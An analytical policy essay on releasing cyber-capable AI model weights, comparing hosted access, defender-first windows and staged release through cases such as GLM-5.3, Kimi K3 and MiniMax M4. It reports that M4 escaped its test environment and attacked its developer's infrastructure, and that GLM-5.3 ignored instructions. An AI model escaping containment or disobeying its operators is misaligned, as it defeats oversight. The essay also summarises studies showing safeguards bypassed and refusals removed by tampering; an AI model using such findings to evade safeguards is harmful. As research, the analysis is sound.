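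A developer that lets only approved institutions download a model can mark each copy so that it can trace a leak to its source. Marking may make recipients more careful, but it can't undo a leak. Approved downloads therefore suit models that a few well-secured institutions need and whose leak would be harmful but tolerable. If a leak could be catastrophic, the developer should keep the weights on its own machines.

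### A public version with some capabilities restricted

A developer can limit what a hosted model does instead of limiting who can use it. The Chinese company MiniMax did this with M4, which it launched as a hosted model on 3 December 2026. The state-run Global Times reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) that MiniMax had observed M4 breaking modern cryptographic schemes during training and testing. The schemes had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. M4 also combined several flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

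The cryptographic result probably sounds worse than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes the broken algorithms as submissions to NIST, the American standards agency. Not every submission becomes a standard, and cryptographers have broken many candidates before NIST adopted anything. Breaking one is impressive, but it does not expose anyone's bank account. It does suggest that a similar model might one day break a scheme that people rely on.

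Most customers lose little from such restrictions, since they want M4 to write code or analyse documents. The restrictions hurt defenders who need the missing abilities but are not on MiniMax's list, which Ma says includes only domestic institutions. Outside evaluators may also learn little about the full version from testing the public one.

MiniMax also delayed releasing the weights of its M4 model. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, the company intends to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. As of 8 December, it had not published the weights.

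Restrictions that work on a hosted model may fail once its weights are published. MiniMax would need to publish a version that really lacks the dangerous abilities, and to check this by trying hard to restore them.

### A defender-first window

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Software security has a similar custom, where a researcher tells a company about a flaw privately and waits for a fix before announcing it. The window helps only if the defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers get the model or an equivalent.

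The best-known example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. According to The Week's *AI arms race*, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it worked too well. The company instead offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several security companies among the partners, and reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the project's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

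If partners have only hosted access, the developer keeps full control of the model during the early-access window. Everyone else has to wait, so the choice of partners matters. Many of the Glasswing partners were large American companies that already had excellent security teams. A volunteer whose code runs in thousands of products might have gained more from a month's access than Apple did. BISI also reports that Anthropic supports open-source security, which partly answers this objection.

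Partners can also cause failures by leaking the model, or by finding a flaw in a competitor's product and not reporting it. Even if partners find 10,000 flaws, someone still has to fix them.

Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the head start lasted until other developers caught up, which Anthropic could not control. Fasano and colleagues think this has now happened, with the release of GLM-5.3 about four months later.

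### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer starts with narrow access and widens it if nothing goes badly wrong. The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released the larger ones later, and the largest came out 264 days after the announcement. GPT-2 is harmless by present standards. Its release shows that a staged release is feasible, but isn't evidence that one has ever averted a disaster.

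Staged release is valuable because the developer can stop partway, but it loses that power if the last step is publishing the weights. Users only have to wait longer. What the developer learns depends on how the steps differ. OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of size, smallest first. This order shows how people use a small version, which is informative if danger grows smoothly with size but misleading if a skill appears only in the largest model. Moving from vetted partners to paying customers reveals more about who wants the model, but not what they would do with the weights.

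Staged release goes wrong when a timetable replaces the checks. If a developer announces the date of the last step without saying what would postpone it, the earlier steps only delay that step and have no bearing on whether it should happen.

### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods against the three aims that Seger and colleagues identify behind open-sourcing.

| Method | Outside evaluation | Beneficial progress | Distributed control |
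|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anyone can question the model, but not look inside it | Supports most applications, except those that need privacy or independence | Very little |
| Vetted access | Approved testers can also try dangerous tasks | Adds security and biology work by approved users | Very little, since the host chooses the users |
| Deeper research access | The best available without a copy of the weights | Helps safety research most | Little, beyond better-informed critics |
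| Approved downloads | Complete, for the recipients | Nearly complete, for the recipients | Some, shared among chosen institutions |
| Defender-first window | Partners mostly test other software, not the model | Mostly in security | Less than before while the window lasts |
| Restricted public version | Says little about the full model | Keeps most ordinary uses | Little, unless the developer publishes the restricted weights |
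| Staged release | Grows with each step | Arrives late | Depends on whether the last step is publication |

A developer can serve the first two aims fairly well by combining ordinary hosted access for most people, vetted access for security teams and biologists, and deeper access for safety researchers. This would be expensive for a small developer, which would have to pay for computing and for staff to vet applicants. If it published the weights instead, users would pay to run the model. This matters for a company like Z.ai. One analyst quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) expected the company's losses to grow as people used its models more.

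Most of these methods leave the developer, or a government pressuring it, in control of who may use the model, and better engineering will not change that. An independent body could choose the partners and researchers instead. This would distribute control more widely, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a model that nobody can take away.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai combined several of these methods when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model had the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai had improved it through further training that included practice at finding software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its ability to build attacks rose more than the company had intended. Z.ai reported these results from its own tests:

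| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm flaws in source code | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on hardened software | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attack-building tasks within six hours | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was therefore level with a leading closed model at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks. This suits defenders fairly well, because they can repair a flaw without building a full attack on it. But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, so the score for the more dangerous skill had more than doubled in two months. The ExploitGym result needs some care because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for the speed at which each model produces text, so it did not represent six hours of clock time.

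Z.ai limited sensitive attack-building features to vetted security partners, eWeek reported. Everyone else could use the rest of the model immediately through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, and the weights were to follow two weeks later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

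Z.ai said it needed the time to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. It also presented the release as a way to help defenders, writing on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws in their code. Axios noted that the company admitted it could not control how people would use or modify the weights once they were published.

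The best-documented checks took place before the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes trials with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of medium or high severity. The oldest dated from 1981, according to SemiAnalysis. The trials measured how well the model could find flaws in other people's software, not whether it was safe to publish, and if anything such impressive results are a reason for more caution.

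Z.ai had promised to carry out safety evaluations and further security work during the interval. noze reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, and lists the licence and the notes on benchmark methods as the new material released with them. Neither shows what the promised checks found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

### Anthropic's report and the replies

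Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, five weeks after the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could help defenders too. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites a direct comparison in which the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56.

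Anthropic sells its models and was judging a competitor that releases its own for free, but other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. On 17 September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had failed Irregular's long attack scenarios, but GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. By the time this was reported in late October, Z.ai could correct the fault only in later versions.

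The finding about safeguards matters less than the finding about capability, because stronger refusals would mainly have deterred casual attackers who use the model without modifying it. Baptista and Chen list Z.ai's protections as systems that screened risky requests, systems that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, which helps explain how Z.ai could describe several layers of protection while Anthropic found no meaningful safeguards.

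According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This counts against the most alarming predictions of immediate harm, but six weeks is a short time, and attackers seldom disclose which tools they used.

In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm over open models may be greater than the threat. But Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on that benchmark, while the newer GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, so Kimi K3's failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

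### Whether two weeks could achieve the purpose

Two weeks, or eleven days if noze's date is right, is enough time to finish tests already under way, but probably too short for a full assessment by outsiders new to the model. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release, and its GLM-5.3 assessment appeared 23 days after the weights did. If Z.ai had given the model to an equally fast evaluator on 14 August and waited for the result, it could have published the weights in early September. An American government agency might have been an awkward choice for a Chinese company, but Z.ai could have asked an evaluator in China or a third country.

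The interval could also have improved the safeguards of the hosted service, but this would have done little for the published model.

Two weeks was much too short for a defender-first window. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publicise it, and the trials of GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,000 flaws. The Glasswing partners had already been using a comparable model for about four months, so the short window mattered more to people without that access, such as volunteer maintainers outside the programme and Chinese companies, which Anthropic does not serve.

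Developers of open models can also rely less and less on such a head start. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, and the gap had narrowed by the time GLM-5.2 was released.

Z.ai fixed the end of its delay in advance, which was a bigger problem than the delay's length. At launch, the company wrote that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. Z.ai may have been willing to postpone publication if a test went badly, but that statement did not commit it to doing so. MiniMax's plan for M4 is better in this respect, because publication depends on finishing the evaluations and some of the evaluators are outsiders.

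Z.ai followed the letter of the 2023 recommendation, which asks developers to use other methods "at least initially". On the more demanding reading, it should also have justified publishing the weights when the wait ended. It could have named an outside evaluator, said beforehand which results would postpone publication, and issued a short report with the weights. Even if this had taken a month, most users would have lost little, since they could use the hosted model in the meantime.

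## What withholding achieves when others publish similar models

A developer that withholds a model's weights delays only the people who cannot get a comparable capability elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, that delay would seldom have been long. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, on 16 June. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 on 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 both at building attacks on software and at breaking into a simulated network. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2's weights, attackers would have waited 41 more days for an open model at least as good, and if Moonshot had withheld K3's, they would have waited 29 days, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

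Opponents of withholding can therefore argue that one developer's restraint deprives its users of a good deal but delays attackers by only a few weeks. The argument is strong when a model has several close rivals and weak when nobody else can match it. It also depends on rivals publishing whatever the developer does, though each of them may be reasoning in the same way about the others.

### Routes to a substitute

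Commey lists several ways around a developer's refusal to publish. A state could train its own model or steal the withheld one, and an insider could leak it. An attacker could buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary or use a model that a rival has published. A customer of a hosted model could also save its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models in 2026 with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Claims about particular models are less certain. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry researchers thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8,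 but this is unproven. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason K3 is weak at building attacks. The explanation is plausible because American companies filter many requests for attack code, so a developer distilling their models would collect few good examples. If it is right, a hosted model's safeguards also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills to other models.

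Commey assigns a rate to each route by which attackers could get a model or its equivalent. A route with a rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average, and the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose attackers would need an average of four years to steal a model, two years to distil it, and one year to get an equivalent from a rival's release. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.75 a year, so the average wait is about seven months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait to only eight months. If rivals stopped publishing instead, the wait would be 16 months.

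Whether one model can replace another also depends on the task. In the simulated attack where K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, the best American models averaged 28.5. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, the best models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. K3 could therefore be enough for someone attacking a small, badly defended company, but not for someone who needed a working attack on a modern browser.

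### Commey's model of delay

Commey's model begins with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to chase substitutes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are a large and scattered group, many of them maintainers of software with little money. The laboratory can choose among four policies:

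- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the weights come out later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes the weights at once, with almost no safeguards.

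If the laboratory chooses controlled access, the excluded groups look for substitutes. A group that finds them at a rate of λ a year has a probability of e^(−λt) of still having none after t years. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. The table shows the results after one year, using Commey's limiting case, in which opportunistic attackers never find a substitute.

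| Group | Has a substitute after a year anyway | Gains access only because of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100% |

Controlled access gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders whenever they obtain the model at a higher rate. Publishing the model then helps defenders more than attackers, if it is equally useful to both. Commey calls the spread of a capability through such unequal access "asymmetric proliferation".

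The result reverses easily. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability over a year as to the defenders'. Even when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, they can gain more from publication if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

The last row of the table matters most for the objection. Withholding may do little against a foreign intelligence service, but it can stop almost everyone who lacks the skill or money to get a similar model another way. A rival's published model is the only substitute these people can easily use. So the objection is much stronger when a comparable model is already free to download than when a hostile state has stolen one or built its own.

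Even if a state already has the capability, Commey considers publication better only if its yearly benefits, including help to defenders, exceed the yearly harm from new opportunistic attacks by enough to offset the one-time loss from making the weights irretrievable. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, offsetting a one-time loss of 10 units requires a net benefit of more than 3.5 units every year.

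### The chance of a successful defender-first window

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds if the defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years, the chance of success is

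μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window is one year. The fraction is then 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product is 0.110, a chance of about 11 per cent.

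| Defenders' rate | Attackers' rate | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Two weeks | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | One year | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 11.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | Two weeks | 9% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | One year | 70% |

In the first three rows, lengthening the window beyond a year achieves almost nothing, because attackers have usually found a substitute by then. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure from 11 to 20 per cent. The last two rows use Commey's baseline rates, which are much more favourable to defenders. Even at those rates, a two-week wait, like the one Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3, would usually be too short. Commey would therefore base the end of a window on milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important software they cover.

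### Which policy comes out best

To compare the four policies, Commey converts access into harm and benefit. Harm depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and rises faster as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse adds a steady amount of harm. Publishing the weights brings larger benefits than controlled access, including privacy and competition, but also causes the one-time loss. Commey adds these up over time, counting later effects less.

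In the baseline case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against treating the window's length as advice, since it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

The window's narrow advantage also depends heavily on the discount rate, which makes a loss one year away count about 30 per cent less than a loss today. Postponing publication by 1.72 years reduces the one-time loss from 0.38 to 0.21, and that reduction of 0.17 is almost four times the window's advantage. If the loss counted in full whenever it came, a window of that length would do worse than publishing at once.

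Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrowing or widening the ranges of the inputs changes these shares a great deal.

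| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With wide ranges, safeguarded open weights still have the largest share, at 33.4 per cent, but controlled access comes within about one percentage point. An advocate of either policy could choose ranges that favour it without choosing absurd ones.

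Within the reference ranges, the speed of substitution, on which the objection rests, affects the results less than the number of amateurs whom publication would equip. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3 per cent in the quarter where attackers find substitutes most slowly to 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they find them fastest. The assumed benefits of openness also matter more than the speed of substitution. Controlled access wins 31.5 per cent of cases where those benefits are smallest and 6.5 per cent where they are largest.

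Commey invented the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms. Nobody has measured the most important ones, which include how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who can attack only with a free model.

The model also fits rival publication less well than theft. It assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when Moonshot put K3 online, both could download it on the same day. In theory, such a release removes the attackers' head start, though one side may still be able to put the released AI to use sooner.

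### How far open models trail closed ones

When a company keeps one of the best models closed, it delays open access to that level of capability until an equally capable open model appears. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It matched each open model with a closed one that did about equally well, then counted the months between their release dates.

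The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

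Two open models are a small sample, and only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer networks. The comparison with 2025, when AISI put the gap at six to ten months, relies on internal tests. AISI warns that the estimate does not apply to other fields. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about two months further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

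In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would follow the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. They did so fairly quickly, and the gap seems to have stayed at around five months while both open and closed models became much more dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee cites GLM-5.3 as proof that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but it compares GLM-5.3 with a model announced five months before the September analysis of GLM-5.3, which is within AISI's range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also within that range, since in November it matched a closed model from June.

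Attackers may wait more or less time than the gap between release dates, because some will steal or distil a closed model sooner and others will take months to learn to use an open one. But suppose attackers reliably had to wait five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range. Defenders who need about five months on average, as in Commey's baseline, would have a 68 per cent chance of finishing in time. Those who average two years would have a 20 per cent chance. Withholding a model can therefore help well-organised defenders a good deal but slow ones very little.

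Price also affects how good a substitute is. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices and leave out the attacker's own labour.

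### Kimi K3: downloadable and usable

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 on 16 July as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Customers could use it through Moonshot's services that day, and Moonshot released the weights eleven days later. Moonshot says in the release announcement, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, that everyone can now download and deploy the model.

Most people can download Kimi K3's weights but can't run the model. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. By comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while K3's weights alone would need 20 such chips.

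Publishing K3 therefore does little for a small hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines, or for a lone hacker with a good home computer. In this respect, publishing a very large model mainly helps large companies and states, which can run it easily and already had the most alternatives.

Other companies soon narrow this difference by hosting the model. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, 张 (2026) names six foreign inference platforms that supported K3 on the day its weights came out, and concludes that the companies supplying computing power are the real winners. Customers of these platforms can choose among hosts, which protects them against a single provider's prices or refusals, but they still have to send their data to a host.

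Attackers can use these hosts too. A host can monitor its customers and ban them, which restores some of the control that Moonshot gave up, but an attacker can look for the most careless host or rent the accelerators directly. Renting 64 accelerators would cost $192 an hour, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each. A criminal gang planning a large theft could afford that, but it would be expensive for someone experimenting out of curiosity.

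A model's size hinders misuse, but only temporarily. Chips become cheaper, and developers can distil a large model into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with the six it published alongside R1. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep them until they can afford to run them. A developer that counts on its model's size to limit misuse should estimate how long that will last.

### What common rules could change

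Suppose that five developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous skill this year, and that four of them each have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If the fifth withholds its model, the chance that at least one such model is published falls only from 100 to 94 per cent. If the other four each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing, it would fall to 19 per cent. One developer's restraint is therefore far more valuable when the others are also restrained, which is the main argument for common rules.

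The prediction that "others will publish anyway" can be true only because everyone believes it. By December 2026, there was less reason to believe it than in July, because Z.ai and MiniMax had both delayed releasing weights for safety reasons and DeepSeek had adopted a policy on when to withhold them.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding common rule. It exempts developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether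 or not they publish the weights.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses at a time. 张 puts the number of parameters K3 uses at a time at 104 billion, so K3 would cross the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size. But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Moonshot says K3's design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, so a model just under the threshold can be considerably more capable than one just under it a year earlier.

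The EU AI Act does not ban publishing a dangerous model. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, but a recall does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. For open weights, the Act's useful requirements are therefore almost entirely those a developer must meet before release. The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. A developer that wanted to avoid the Act could exclude Europeans in its licence, but this would not keep the weights out of Europe.

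#### The United States

American policy mostly encourages publication. Commey notes that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models. The House committee complains that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete with Chinese models on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. Critics may therefore say that an American developer that withholds a model is giving the market to China.

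The committee fears that American companies will depend on Chinese models as rural telephone carriers once depended on Huawei's equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. This problem is separate from misuse, since companies can become dependent on even a harmless model. The committee also describes breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. As Amodei argued in July, banning American businesses from using such models would not stop an attacker like this one.

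Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Such rules would affect what American developers publish, but an attacker could still use a model released by a Chinese developer.

#### Export controls

Governments can control a hosted model much more easily than a published one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No government could have forced a similar shutdown of Kimi K3 after its weights were published on 27 July.

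The episode shows that export controls on hosted models can work. It also gives customers a good reason to want open weights, since a single government directive cut off people in every country, including Americans.

Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are the obvious candidate, since a developer needs them before it has a model to publish. Commey writes that the United States may delay the next Chinese models by restricting chips, but cannot stop a laboratory from releasing one it has already finished. In January 2026, the United States relaxed its controls and began to review exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

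Moonshot says it trained K3 with limited computing power and partly made up for this through efficiency. The chip controls may still have worked, because Moonshot might have trained a stronger model with more chips. But the controls are a way to delay all Chinese models, dangerous or not, and they give a developer no reason to withhold a dangerous one.

#### China

China's government regulates AI services more closely than the publication of model weights. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer AI to the Chinese public must meet content, data and privacy requirements, and some must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Commey points out that these rules give the authorities no power to recall copies of weights held abroad. The rules' stated scope also excludes research and companies' internal use.

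Chinese policy promotes open models abroad. The House committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and sees the free models as a deliberate way to create dependence. It also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricted access, one of the main sources of substitutes for withheld models would shrink, and withholding by developers elsewhere would achieve more. Beijing's motive might have nothing to do with safety, and attackers inside China could keep their access.

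#### Testing across borders

A full treaty on dangerous models looks distant, but a narrower rule might be possible. The British and American institutes published their first results on K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used the hosted version and could run only a few tests because of how it was set up. Even so, foreign governments can evidently learn something important about a Chinese model before its weights are irreversibly released.

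Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the results or act on them. A modest agreement could require developers in each country to host a highly capable model for a fixed period before publishing it, let a trusted evaluator test it, and respond to the findings. According to Commey, China and other participants in the World AI Conference agreed in July to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Countries might be able to negotiate such an agreement there. But each side would have to trust the other's evaluators with a model that might reveal military or commercial secrets, and there is little sign of such trust.

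### Commercial interest in either choice

Commey assumes that a developer chooses the policy that maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it must bear. That share is usually small, since the victims of a cyberattack can rarely make an AI developer pay. Suppose it is 2 per cent. If publishing the model would bring 5 units of extra profit and cause 80 units of extra harm, the developer counts only 1.6 units of the harm and publishes, which is bad for society. If publishing would instead prevent 80 units of harm by helping defenders, but hosting the model would bring 5 units more profit, the developer counts only 1.6 units of that benefit and withholds, which is also bad for society.

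A company that sells access to its model earns subscription fees, collects data on how people use the model and makes customers dependent on it. Withholding the weights protects these commercial benefits, even if it doesn't protect anyone from attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the most critical assessment of the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Z.ai, but CAISI, which sells nothing, also rated the model highly.

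Companies can also profit from publishing a model, because it can become the standard that other companies build on or reduce what a competitor can charge. Meta argued for its Llama models partly on these grounds and acknowledged that it would benefit if they were widely used. Chip makers and cloud companies profit when more people run models, whoever made them. 张 reports that Nvidia, a leading signatory of the July letter in favour of open weights, also led a new alliance of 37 organisations for open and secure AI. An Anthropic employee asked why Nvidia's chief executive did not publish the code of CUDA, the software that ties many developers to Nvidia's chips. Other users mocked the question, but it was fair, because companies tend to favour openness for the products that others sell.

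Short delays are hard to interpret for the same reason. Z.ai said it held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety, and seems to have published them after eleven days. Moonshot also waited eleven days to publish K3's weights, and said it was working out technical details with the companies that would run the model. During both delays, the developer was the only seller of its new model. A delay is better evidence of concern for safety when the developer gives something up by waiting, or when outside testers can extend the delay.

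Commey recommends assessing the security benefits of a policy separately from the developer's profits. A developer that withholds a model could state which attackers it expects to delay and for how long, and one that publishes could name the substitutes it thinks make withholding pointless. Commey also wants developers to say what would make them reconsider, such as a new foreign release or a sharp fall in the cost of running a model. Outsiders could check these claims a few months later, which is harder to do with a general appeal to safety or openness.

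## Safeguards that survive publication of the weights

With a built-in safeguard that nobody could remove, a developer could safely publish model weights that it would otherwise have to withhold. Researchers have not built such a safeguard, but they have found ways to make some dangerous abilities harder to recover. How much these methods should count in favour of publication depends on the resources an attacker would need to undo them.

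### Filters and trained refusals

The filters around a hosted model are separate programs that are not part of its weights, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a host can label everything its model produces as AI-generated with a hidden mark, but someone running their own copy can leave out the mark too.

Trained refusals are kept in the published weights, but refusal training mostly affects when a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Further training can therefore restore the old behaviour without teaching the model anything new.

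*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing help. Every model, including five with extra defences against tampering, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. The condition about general ability matters because heavier tampering made some models agree to everything but probably left them too incompetent to help a criminal.

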